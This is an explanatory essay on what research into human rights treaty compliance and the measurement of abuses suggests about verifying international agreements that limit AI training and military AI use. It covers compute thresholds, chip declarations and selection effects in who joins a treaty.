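# What research on human rights treaty compliance predicts about verifying AI agreements

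## What human rights treaties ask of states, and what an AI agreement would have to check

In human rights treaties, governments promise one another to respect the rights of the people they govern, for instance by not torturing them and by giving them fair trials. The main United Nations (UN) treaties date from 1965 onwards, and governments have often broken them. In 2002, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that states that had joined these treaties often behaved no better than states that had not. Since then, political scientists and lawyers have tried to measure what the treaties change.

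Their results bear on whether governments would keep a promise to show restraint in how they build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and on how anyone would know. Governments have begun to talk about such restraint. Very little published work links the two fields, so anyone who applies the human rights evidence to AI is mostly making inferences.

### The treaties and the tools

The UN counts nine core human rights treaties. Two broad covenants of 1966 cover civil and political rights (such as free speech and fair trial) and economic, social and cultural rights (such as work, health and education). The other seven deal with racial discrimination (1965), discrimination against women (1979), torture (1984), children (1989), migrant workers (1990), people with disabilities (2006) and enforced disappearance (2006), in which a state seizes people and then denies holding them. A state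 binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it, a formal step that usually comes some time after signing. Each treaty has a committee of independent experts, called a treaty body, that monitors it.

These committees have no police and cannot fine anyone. What the system has instead is a set of ways to find out and talk about what governments do:

- State reports: every few years a government sends the treaty body an account of how it carries out the treaty, and the committee questions its delegates.
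- Shadow reports: civil society groups send the committee their own accounts, to supplement or correct the official one.
- Individual complaints: a person who claims to be a victim can bring a case to the committee, if the state has accepted that procedure.
- Inquiries: several committees can investigate when they receive reliable information about grave or systematic violations.
- The Universal Periodic Review (UPR): in the UN Human Rights Council, states review one another's records every few years, whichever treaties they have ratified.
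- Visits: under a 2002 protocol to the torture convention, international and national inspectors enter prisons and police stations.

### Compliance and effectiveness, monitoring and verification

A state can comply with a treaty that has not changed its behavior. Iceland complies with the UN protocol banning executions, which it ratified in 1991, but it had carried out its last execution in 1830 and abolished the death penalty in 1928.

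Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what the treaty requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness means that the treaty makes conduct better than it would otherwise have been. A treaty can be effective even when a state doesn't comply with it. If a country's police torture a thousand people a year, and ratification lowers the number to six hundred through lawsuits and embarrassment, the treaty has spared four hundred people a year even though the country is still violating it.

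Like Iceland with human rights treaties, a country with no large data centre could ratify a limit on training AI models and comply without changing anything it does. A hundred such countries would give the agreement a high compliance rate without reducing AI training.

Monitoring is any regular gathering and review of information about how the parties behave. Verification is monitoring strong enough to let one party detect another's violation without trusting its word. A government's written report to a committee that its prisons are free of torture is a form of monitoring. It comes much closer to verification when a foreign doctor arrives unannounced and chooses which prisoners to examine. Such a visit is also an example of intrusive verification, which requires access to a state's or company's sites, equipment, records or staff. Most human rights tools provide only monitoring. Enforcement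 means penalizing a party after someone has found a violation.

### AI agreements in December 2026

An AI agreement is a commitment between states, binding or not, about developing or using advanced AI. This excludes company pledges, such as the commitments by leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others that experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

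A human rights treaty on AI already exists, but it is not in force. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Union (EU), opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. It showed one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

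Even in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would not cover most of what worries people about advanced AI. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law (Council of Europe, 2024). It excludes national defence, and it covers research and development on systems not yet available for use only if testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties would have to submit a report within two years of joining.

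Critics first objected to the security exception. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the principles were "overbroad and fraught with caveats". Lawyers at Bird & Bird, in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, pointed to a vague reporting mechanism with no strict enforcement criteria. No state has yet had to carry out the treaty, so these criticisms could prove too pessimistic. For limits on training, though, the research exception looks like the bigger gap, because developers train and test a model before they release it, and such limits would have to cover that period.

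The United States and China are further from a treaty, but their restraint would matter most. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held a first session in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Days later, both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super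 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify a call or what each side would have to notify. Such a hotline is useful in a crisis, but it is not verification, because it carries only what each government chooses to send.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but did not define it.

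The most specific item came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. In the Reuters story behind AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said the agreement was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described it as covering "major" military actions. Those are different rules, and nobody can check either until the parties pick one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Either rule would be hard to check, because an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks "approve" in two seconds look the same from outside the building. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

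No government has accepted a binding international limit on AI training, but many have been drafted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these drafts, most of which would regulate by compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute comes from physical chips that few firms can make. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ operations, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. Tolga Bilge's draft sets several limits. Only a joint international laboratory could train a model above 10²³ operations, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

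The starting points, 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, differ by a factor of ten thousand, which changes what inspectors would have to look for. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so one chip running for a month would reach roughly 10²¹. Reaching 10²⁵ in the same month would take about ten thousand chips. Inspectors can hope to find a building with that many chips in it, but finding every single chip would be harder.

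Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would set a compute threshold and, above it, require audits of models, information security and company governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would have the power to pause development. Tests of a model's abilities are much less settled than a count of operations, and the UK's institute conceded in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be no help to an amateur trying to build a weapon.

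### What differs between the two fields

Treaties on different subjects are monitored and enforced in very different ways. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015) explains the differences by which states have a stake in compliance. In trade, one country lowers its barriers because another does, so a government whose exporters lose out has good reason to bring a case. Human rights treaties contain no such exchange. If police in one country beat a prisoner, a government on the other side of the world loses nothing, so these treaties rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints. In disarmament, every state cares whether any other state cheats, which is why independent inspection matters there. This explanation seems right, but the paper, which is about drug-resistant infections, only sketches it and does not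 test it. There are also exceptions, such as the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

AI agreements could fall on either side of that divide. A rule against using AI to persecute dissidents protects a state's own people, so the evidence from human rights treaties should apply to it almost directly. A limit on training AI models protects foreigners as well. Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers favour international agreements partly because harm from AI crosses borders. If it does, rival governments would have a motive to monitor one another and fund the monitoring, a motive they have never had with prisons. But the rivalry also raises the reward for cheating. A government might well train a forbidden model for fear of falling behind a rival, whereas that fear does not lead governments to torture.

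Complaints and shadow reports about torture depend on victims who survive and talk, and on the relatives, lawyers or doctors who usually know something. A training run over the legal limit has no victim while it is going on, and the people who know about it are the engineers doing it, whose employer pays them and may have bound them to confidentiality. But a very large training run is harder to hide than torture, because it needs chips and electricity on an industrial scale, while a few people can torture someone in a back room with almost no equipment. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

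Human rights treaties also mostly concern what governments do themselves, so a government that reports on its prisons is reporting on its own staff. Most advanced AI, however, is built by companies. That could help, because a government can send auditors into a company without implicating itself, and the Council of Europe convention would oblige each party to set up independent domestic oversight. But the government may equally not know what the company is doing, or may know and protect the company as a national asset. The convention lets each party declare how it will handle private firms. According to the Dutch register, Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

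The speed of AI development mostly makes an agreement harder to verify. The convention gives a new party two years to file its first report. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in work that Scholefield and colleagues review, argue for revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. A threshold could change a dozen times before the first report arrived. A late finding is also less useful when it concerns AI. Inspectors who learn that guards beat prisoners last year can still help whoever is in the cells now, but if they learn that a company trained a dangerous model last year, copies may already be out of anyone's reach. Chip factories and large data centres, however, take years to build, so observers have time to notice them.

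Secrecy may be the hardest of these differences. No government has a legitimate interest in hiding how it treats prisoners, even if many claim one, but AI developers have good reason to protect a model's weights, since anyone who copies that file of numbers has the model. Armed forces have their own reasons for secrecy. An inspector with enough access to catch a violation may also have enough to steal secrets. The former US officials in Chow's report recommended the talks with Beijing because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is what Beijing would fear. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

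Yet checking some AI rules might be less intrusive than inspecting a prison, where inspectors have to talk to prisoners and look at their injuries. A limit on compute concerns a quantity, which in principle someone could check without reading the model or its training data. But to check a rule limiting a model's capabilities, someone has to use the model.

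## Who joins, and whether joining changes behaviour

A government that has ratified the torture convention usually differs in other ways from one that hasn't. It may be richer, or at peace, or have a freer press, and any of these could explain why its police beat fewer people. Before 2002, hardly anyone had tried to separate a treaty's effect from the effects of these other differences. Linda Camp Keith did in 1999, but only for the covenant on civil and political rights. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, tested the main universal and regional treaties together, using data on 166 countries over nearly forty years.

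### What Hathaway measured

The data cover genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's share of seats in parliament. There are 6,474 observations from 1960 to 1999, each for one country in one year, although gaps in the records left most tests with far fewer. For torture, Hathaway's researchers read the US State Department's annual reports and scored each country from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant).

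On simple averages, countries that had ratified the universal treaties did better than countries that hadn't, often by very little. Members of the torture convention averaged 2.70 on the torture scale and non-members 2.76. The gap was wider for the covenant on civil and political rights, whose members averaged 3.77 and non-members 4.66 on a seven-point scale of civil liberty where lower is better. But governments with terrible records joined too. Members of the genocide convention accounted for about half the observations where no genocide was under way, and 47% of those where governments were killing between 64,000 and 128,000 people a year. In a later summary for general readers, Hathaway (2003) listed Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the torture convention's members with well-documented abuses.

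Averages like these cannot show what the treaties caused, so Hathaway turned to regression, a method for estimating how much one factor matters while holding others fixed. Stripped down, the model looks like this:

rating this year = a × (rating last year) + b × (years since ratification) + controls + a constant for each country + a time trend

The model includes last year's rating because police forces keep their habits, and the best guess at how much a country tortures this year is usually how much it tortured last year. With that rating included, the treaty's estimated effect includes only what the rating doesn't already predict. The controls are factors other researchers had linked to repression, such as war, population, income, trade, foreign aid, democracy and whether the regime is new. The constants, which statisticians call country dummies, account for permanent differences between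 countries, so the model mostly compares Norway after ratification with Norway before it. The trend accounts for steady change across the whole world.

That leaves *b*, the number Hathaway was after. Higher ratings mean worse abuse, so a positive *b* means that members behaved worse than the other factors would lead one to expect. (Most of the ratings are ranked categories, so the actual estimates come from a variant called ordered probit, which works out how each factor shifts a country's chances of landing in a worse category.)

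### What the regressions found

Hathaway reported ten estimates for the universal treaties and their optional add-ons. Only two, for the genocide and torture conventions, were statistically significant, and both linked membership with worse ratings.

Those two results are fragile. The genocide result disappeared when Hathaway removed the country dummies, and the torture result appeared only without them. Both disappeared when she replaced the count of years since ratification with a yes-or-no variable, although that change also produced a new significant result for the civil and political covenant, again linking ratification to worse ratings. Even if ratification had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or more false positives about 9% of the time, and these ten tests overlapped. The regional treaties showed a similar pattern, with several links to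 worse ratings and two to better ones, neither of which survived changes to the model.

So the solid finding is that ratification did not visibly help. The more famous finding, that it may hurt, rests on much less.

Full democracies, those scoring 10 on a ten-point scale, did somewhat better. Those that ratified the convention on women's political rights had fewer men in parliament than expected, and those that accepted individual complaints under the civil and political covenant had better civil liberty. Ratifying the genocide convention was also associated with less genocide, though for that test Hathaway had to include countries scoring 8 or above. But full democracies that ratified the torture convention had worse torture ratings than expected, although no full democracy ever scored a 4 or 5, the worst ratings. When Hathaway widened the group to include weaker democracies, most of the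 favourable results disappeared.

Even the finding about torture in democracies may not hold. *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway 2007) cites a newer study which found that joining the torture convention reduced torture in fully democratic countries and increased it in undemocratic ones.

### Ratification as a cheap statement

Hathaway's explanation starts from the fact that treaties are meant to change what governments do and also let governments declare what they stand for. In a free trade agreement the two go together, because a country's partners will soon notice and object if it signs and then raises its tariffs. With a human rights treaty, a government can declare its support without changing its behaviour, because ratification is public but few people can see inside the country's prisons. Hathaway compares ratification to a vote in the US Congress that pleases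 constituents whether or not it has any effect.

On this account, ratification does harm by easing pressure that might have forced reforms. A brutal government can point to the ratification when it is criticised, and so can an aid donor or foreign investor criticised for dealing with that government. This can happen without anyone lying, since a foreign minister may sign in good faith and then find that the police won't change.

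Hathaway's explanation is plausible, but she built it to fit the results and did not measure whether pressure fell after ratification. It also assumes that governments gain something by ratifying, and later work found little sign of that. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, quote a paper by Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons that found "almost no evidence" that states can expect tangible or intangible rewards for ratifying. This doesn't refute the theory, because being left alone is different from being rewarded, and governments may expect rewards that never arrive. But anyone who argues that dictators ratify for aid money has to account for the lack of evidence that they receive it.

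Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, share much of Hathaway's pessimism. They studied repression from 1976 to 1999, when the average state ratified more and more treaties while the share of states reported as repressive grew. Guatemala had ratified all six of the most important treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. They call such ratifications empty promises and argue that governments sometimes hide behind them while repression gets worse. But activists can quote an empty promise back at the government that made it, and the statistical results suggested that ties to global civil society did improve behaviour. If so, the same treaty can both worsen and improve behaviour, and an estimated effect near zero may be the sum of the two.

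Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks criticized Hathaway's study in 2003. They mainly objected that it treats ratification as the moment when a treaty starts to work, whereas ratification is one step in a longer process by which a country adopts a norm. A careful government may rewrite its police laws before it ratifies. The improvement then appears in Hathaway's data in the years before membership, so the study doesn't attribute it to the treaty. They also suggested that abuses may become easier to see in countries that join, which would distort the measurements.

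Hathaway had already conceded three limitations. Most of the tests covered less than two decades, which may be too short to detect a slow change in habits. The treaties might also have raised standards among members and non-members alike, in which case comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect, though the time trends gave little support to this. Finally, bad behaviour might have led to ratification, rather than the other way round. Hathaway had looked for a statistical way to rule that out and hadn't found one.

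### How selection misleads

A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that comes from who joins. It can make a treaty look much more or less effective than it is.

A treaty that has no effect can appear to work if countries with better records are more likely to join. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, the police torture 10 people a year in each of fifty countries and 100 a year in each of the other fifty. If forty of the milder countries and ten of the harsher ones join a treaty that changes nothing, members average 28 victims a year and non-members 82. Comparing those averages would make it look as if the treaty had prevented two-thirds of the torture in member countries.

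Now suppose that ten mild countries and forty harsh ones join, and that the treaty cuts torture by a quarter in every member. Members then average about 62 victims a year instead of 82, while non-members average 28. The treaty spares more than a thousand people a year across the fifty members, but a simple comparison with non-members makes the treaty look harmful.

Comparing each country with its own past, as Hathaway does with country dummies, fixes both mistakes, because harsh countries were harsh before they joined. But it doesn't help when something else changes at about the time a country joins. Suppose growing protests lead one of the harsh governments to increase its torture from 100 victims to 140, and also to ratify the treaty. The treaty then cuts the torture by a quarter, to 105 victims. Anyone who compares the country before and after ratification will see torture rise from 100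 to 105 and may well blame the treaty.

### Why dictatorships join the torture convention

The protest example is close to an argument by James Vreeland, which Hollyer and Rosendorff summarise. Dictatorships differ in how much opposition they allow. Where opposition parties exist, some people speak up and cross limits that aren't clear to them, and the government tortures them for it. The same parties press the government to join human rights agreements. A dictatorship without any opposition may torture less, because everyone is too frightened to defy it, and nobody in the country presses it to sign. Torture and ratification then rise together even if neither causes the other.

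To check whether worse torturers join, Hollyer and Rosendorff looked only at the years before an autocrat ratified, when the treaty could not yet have had any effect. On an index of torture, autocrats who went on to ratify the torture convention had worse scores than autocrats who never did. In their earlier work, eventual signatories were about 15% more likely to get the worst score. One of their examples is Idriss Déby of Chad, who signed in 1995 after several years of torturing opponents and surviving attempted coups. On a broader index of political terror, however, the link was significant for the genocide convention but not for the torture convention.

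Vreeland's account can't be the full explanation, because the link between torture and later ratification remained when Hollyer and Rosendorff controlled for opposition parties in the legislature. They argue that by signing the torture convention, a dictator shows the opposition that he doesn't plan to lose power. The convention obliges its members to prosecute or extradite torturers, so a dictator who signs, keeps torturing and then loses power is worse off than if he hadn't signed. Consistent with this, they found that autocrats who join human rights treaties stay in office longer. That could also be a selection effect, since leaders who already feel secure have less to fear from signing.

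In both Vreeland's account and theirs, the audience for joining a treaty is domestic. That would explain why Nielsen and Simmons found so few rewards from abroad.

Hathaway argued in 2007 that before joining a treaty, a government considers whether anyone will be able to hold it to the terms. A dictator has little to worry about, so a bad human rights record makes no difference to whether he ratifies. An elected government with a bad record hesitates because judges and legislators may use the treaty against it. If this is right, the governments a treaty could change most are among the most likely to stay out. The main exception may be new and unstable democracies, where Simmons later found small improvements after ratification.

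Hathaway's 2002 data illustrate what happens when joining is more burdensome. Members of the torture convention can separately accept Article 21, which lets other states file complaints against them. Nearly all that did also accepted complaints from individuals. Among countries scoring 6 or higher for democracy, the share that had joined each was as follows.

| Torture rating | Joined the torture convention | Accepted Article 21 |
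|---|---|---|
| 1 (least torture) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most torture) | 51% | 2% |

Joining the convention was a very poor predictor of whether the police in these countries tortured people, but accepting Article 21, which lets states complain about one another, was a good one. No state had ever used the article when Hathaway wrote, so even a faint prospect of complaints, from states or individuals, seems to have deterred countries that tortured from accepting complaint procedures. Yet after controlling for other factors, countries that accepted the article behaved no better than expected, so acceptance reflected how they already behaved, with no sign that it changed them.

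### Screening and constraining at the IMF

The clearest argument over whether treaties change behaviour or attract countries that would have complied anyway is about payment restrictions. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international business, such as imports or interest on loans. A country can belong to the Fund for years before it accepts this obligation. In 2000 Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for the obvious reasons a government might want them. Hathaway contrasted this finding with human rights, arguing that information about payment restrictions is easy to get, so a government can't gain from a false promise.

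Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the obligation might screen countries instead of constraining them. The IMF had long encouraged governments to remove their restrictions first and to accept Article VIII only when they didn't expect to need them again. On that reading, the countries that accepted were already likely to comply. Von Stein used a statistical model meant to capture the unobserved reasons for joining, such as a government's determination to keep its economy open, and found that the commitment itself then had little effect.

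Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal, accepting that selection was a real problem but arguing that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about factors nobody can observe. They matched countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that hadn't, and still found the effect. They also pointed out that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them.

That last point seems right, and the rest is hard to settle. Matching works only if researchers have measured the factors that matter, and the data don't include political will. Von Stein's method tries to account for political will, but it requires more assumptions. Both sides agreed, though, that countries that accept Article VIII restrict payments less, which may be all a bank needs to know when deciding whether to lend.

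### What this predicts for AI agreements

Nobody has run tests like these on AI agreements, which are too new and too few. The predictions here are inferences from the human rights and IMF evidence.

If joining an AI agreement places little burden on a state and checking is weak, other governments should learn very little from a signature. This prediction is based on the torture convention, which countries joined at similar rates however much they tortured. The Council of Europe's AI convention looks similar because it has a security exception and a vague reporting duty, so its 21 signatories have not shown much by signing.

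The first states to join an agreement limiting AI training will probably be those with the least to give up, such as states with no large data centres and no company close to the threshold. In the IMF case, too, countries joined once compliance had become easy. Members could therefore train far fewer large models than non-members even if the agreement had no effect. It would be better to compare each country's training with its own earlier plans, such as its chip orders and data centre permits from before the talks began. Even that comparison could wrongly credit the agreement if a government signed because its AI programme was already failing.

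Other governments may sign because they have something to hide. Hathaway suggested that countries that are *not* complying gain the most from the statement they make by ratifying, since they are the ones under pressure. A government that others suspect of a secret training run would have a strong motive to accept a limit that nobody could check. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a state's incentives on entering may depend heavily on the gap between the leader in AI and the next closest state. A state in second place might sign mainly to keep the leader from advancing.

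The same paper gives a reason to expect better of AI agreements than of human rights treaties. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted costly international inspections that intruded on their sovereignty, and the paper attributes this to how strongly they believed in the danger. It assumes that states joining an AI agreement would take the risk about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because many leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the two risks. The argument is weak where it infers what governments believe from what these figures believe. The paper reasons that a state willing to negotiate a limit would probably share their conviction, but many governments have negotiated and joined human rights treaties without much conviction. A state's willingness to accept inspectors would be better evidence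 that it believes in the danger than its willingness to negotiate.

An entry condition could test for that. Hathaway proposed that countries might have to show that they meet certain standards, or serve a probationary period, before joining a human rights treaty. For an AI agreement, the natural condition would be for a country to declare how many AI chips it has and where they are before it joins.

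A government might declare 200,000 chips while manufacturers' sales records show 260,000 delivered to its territory. If the missing 60,000 were H100s, they could carry out a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about five days. The government would have to explain the gap or stay out of the agreement. A government planning to cheat would have to reveal the chips it meant to use or tell a specific lie that someone might later catch, which is much riskier than signing a statement of principles. Smuggled chips would appear in neither the declaration nor the sales records, so the condition would catch only some cheats.

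Checks after entry also affect who joins. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests aiming for verification and enforcement that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. A one-month run would then take over eight years. A government that wanted to cheat would gain so little under such checks that it might not join, and its absence would be some evidence of that intention.

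Screening might be more useful for AI treaties than for human rights treaties. A treaty that only admits countries that don't torture does nothing for prisoners elsewhere. But a government considering a pause in training mostly wants to know whether its rival will pause too, and it needn't care whether the treaty is the cause. However, meeting an entry condition only shows what a country was like when it joined, and both its government and what it would gain by breaking the limit can change afterwards.

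Stricter terms may also reduce membership. Hathaway warned that they could lead states to opt out of human rights treaties altogether. A torture treaty can still do some good in other countries if one government stays out, but a limit on AI training would probably fail if either the United States or China stayed out, because the other would have little reason to remain.

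## How violations are counted, and why better monitoring can make a record look worse

Nobody knows how many prisoners police beat each year. The torture ratings in Hathaway's regressions, like most of the numbers researchers use to judge human rights treaties, are based on written reports. The US State Department and Amnesty International each publish an annual account of abuses around the world, and teams of academics turn the text into scores.

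Two sets of scores dominate the research. The Political Terror Scale runs from 1 (little or no abuse) to 5 (widespread abuse), with a separate score for each organisation whose reports it uses. The Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) data give each country separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings outside the law. A higher CIRI score is better, so 0 for torture means torture was frequent.

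On both measures, the world's average hardly changed from around 1980 to 2010, although democracy spread and monitoring improved. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that governments had come to respect human rights more, and that the scores did not show this because the reports had become stricter.

### How a record gets worse while conduct improves

Suppose a country's police torture 100 people in one year, and monitors learn about 40% of the cases. Ten years later the police torture 80 people, but monitors now learn about 60%. Recorded cases rise by 20%, from 40 to 48, even though torture has fallen by 20%. With the detection rate up by half, recorded cases would fall only if torture fell by more than a third.

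Coders usually grade reports rather than count cases, but a report that lists more abuses tends to get a worse grade. Fariss uses the State Department's reports on Guatemala for three years as an example.

| Year | CIRI torture score | Words in the whole report | Words on torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 0 (frequent) | 3,930 | 329 |
| 1991 | 1 (some) | 5,768 | 562 |
| 2001 | 0 (frequent) | 32,064 | 3,669 |

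Guatemala's police may have tortured more people in 2001 than in 1991. But the State Department also wrote more than six times as much about torture in 2001, so we can't tell from the score how much of the change came from the longer coverage.

Monitors have also looked in more places, with help from a growing number of local groups, and for more kinds of abuse. In the 1960s and 1970s Amnesty focused on political prisoners. It didn't document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had been seizing opponents for years.

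Definitions have widened too. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights held that acts it had once classed as inhuman and degrading treatment might count as torture in future. Wider definitions can distort a record for longer than better detection can, because detection can't go above 100% but monitors can keep adding acts to the list of violations indefinitely.

Human rights reports can become more detailed without abuse getting worse. Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?* summarises work by Park, Greene and Colaresi, who used software to map the topics in reports by the State Department, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. As more information became available, the maps gained more specific entries under each right. A new entry on working conditions, for instance, may only describe in more detail something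 that was already happening.

### Fariss's model

Fariss treats a government's respect for people's physical safety as a latent variable, one that can't be observed directly but affects things that can. Each country has one value for each year, written θ (theta), and a higher value means less abuse. Fariss assumes that this year's θ is probably close to last year's, and the model then adjusts θ to fit thirteen indicators.

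Eight of the indicators come from monitors' reports: the four CIRI scores, the two versions of the Political Terror Scale, Hathaway's torture scale, and another torture scale that covers 1995 to 2005. The other five are yes-or-no records of large-scale or political killing, such as whether a government committed genocide in a given year.

For each indicator, the model works out a position:

position = β × θ + chance

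Here β (beta) is how closely the indicator follows θ. The score depends on where the position falls among a set of thresholds. CIRI's torture score has two thresholds. A country below the lower one gets 0, a country between them gets 1, and a country above the upper one gets 2.

Suppose an imaginary country's police behave the same way in 1985 and 2005, so its θ is 0.5 in both years, and β is 1. If the lower threshold is 0 in 1985, the model's formula gives the country a 38% chance of a score of 0, "frequent torture". If the threshold has risen to 1 by 2005, the chance is 62%.

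Earlier models kept every threshold fixed. Fariss let the thresholds for the eight report-based indicators change from year to year but kept those for the five killing indicators fixed. He had to fix some of them because raising every country's θ and every threshold by the same amount would leave all the scores unchanged, so the data could not distinguish better governments from stricter monitors.

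He chose the killing records as the fixed point for two reasons. The researchers who keep them revise them when new evidence of an old massacre turns up, whereas nobody revises the State Department's 1981 report on Guatemala. Mass killing is also much harder to miss than torture.

A computer simulation then estimates θ, β and the thresholds together, for 9,267 combinations of country and year from 1949 to 2010. Estimated average protection is flat if the thresholds are fixed, but if they are allowed to change over time, it worsens until the late 1970s and then improves through 2010.

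The thresholds became stricter for six of the eight report-based indicators. One exception was political imprisonment. Fariss finds this exception reassuring because Amnesty was founded to document political imprisonment and had looked hard for it from the start. The other exception was the torture scale that covers only eleven years, which may be too few to show a trend.

The model with moving thresholds also fits the data better than the fixed version, by about 1,300 on a measure where a gap of ten already counts as substantial. That is good evidence that the reports and the killing records diverged over time, but it can't establish which of the two measured ordinary torture more accurately.

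### What the correction does to the treaty results

Fariss then compared members and non-members of the torture convention using both versions of θ, controlling for democracy, income, population and the previous year's θ. With fixed thresholds, ratification was associated with worse protection, as in earlier studies, but with moving thresholds it was associated with better protection.

The reversal makes sense because countries almost never leave a treaty after ratifying it, so most observations of members come from later years, when monitors were stricter. In uncorrected scores, some of the effect of stricter monitoring therefore looks like worse behavior under the treaty. Hathaway's regressions included a time trend, which would account for monitoring that tightened steadily and equally everywhere, so Fariss's result may weaken them less than it weakens simpler comparisons.

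The gap between Fariss's two estimates is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.004). The positive estimate by itself is less certain, because its p-value of just under 0.1 misses the usual 5% standard. Fariss also warned that these regressions weren't designed to show causes, so some or all of the positive link could be a selection effect. Fariss's follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), extended the argument to UN human rights treaties more generally.

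Chilton and Posner argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) that the new positive results may be as misleading as the old negative ones. On Fariss's scores, the improvement seems to have started in the 1970s, before any country could ratify the torture convention. If rights protection and treaty membership both rise over several decades, they will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

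Chilton and Posner tried five ways of allowing for such trends, on three treaties, and found no robust link between ratification and better conduct. They also ran a placebo test, in which they assigned countries imaginary ratifications at random and repeated the same regressions thousands of times. The positive results for the real treaties were within the range that random ratification produced. They used a deliberately simple set-up and didn't look for effects that appear only in some kinds of country, such as new democracies, so they haven't ruled those out.

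The correction therefore weakens the case that ratification does harm, without doing much to show that it helps.

Fariss's model also doesn't correct for the distortion that Goodman and Jinks suspected, that abuses become easier to see in countries that join a treaty. The model's thresholds change from year to year, but in any given year they are the same for every country, so the model doesn't adjust for a government that starts letting monitors into its prisons when it ratifies.

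### Whether fewer massacres mean less torture

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, David Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) reran Fariss's model after replacing every indicator of lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers. They got an identical trend of improvement. Cingranelli helped create the CIRI scores, so he had some stake in whether they were misleading.

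The structure of the model explains this result. When the thresholds for the reports can change every year, those changes can account for almost any worldwide change in what the reports contain. The long-run trend then has to come from the indicators with fixed thresholds, all of which record killing. In an online appendix, Cingranelli and Filippov found similar trends using the five killing indicators alone. When they let all the indicators have a similar influence on θ, the improvement disappeared.

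Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that his critics had focused on changes in how academics code the reports, while he was writing about changes in the standard monitors use to produce them. He also defended treating mass killing as part of the same process of repression as other abuses, and supported his conclusion with simulations and further models.

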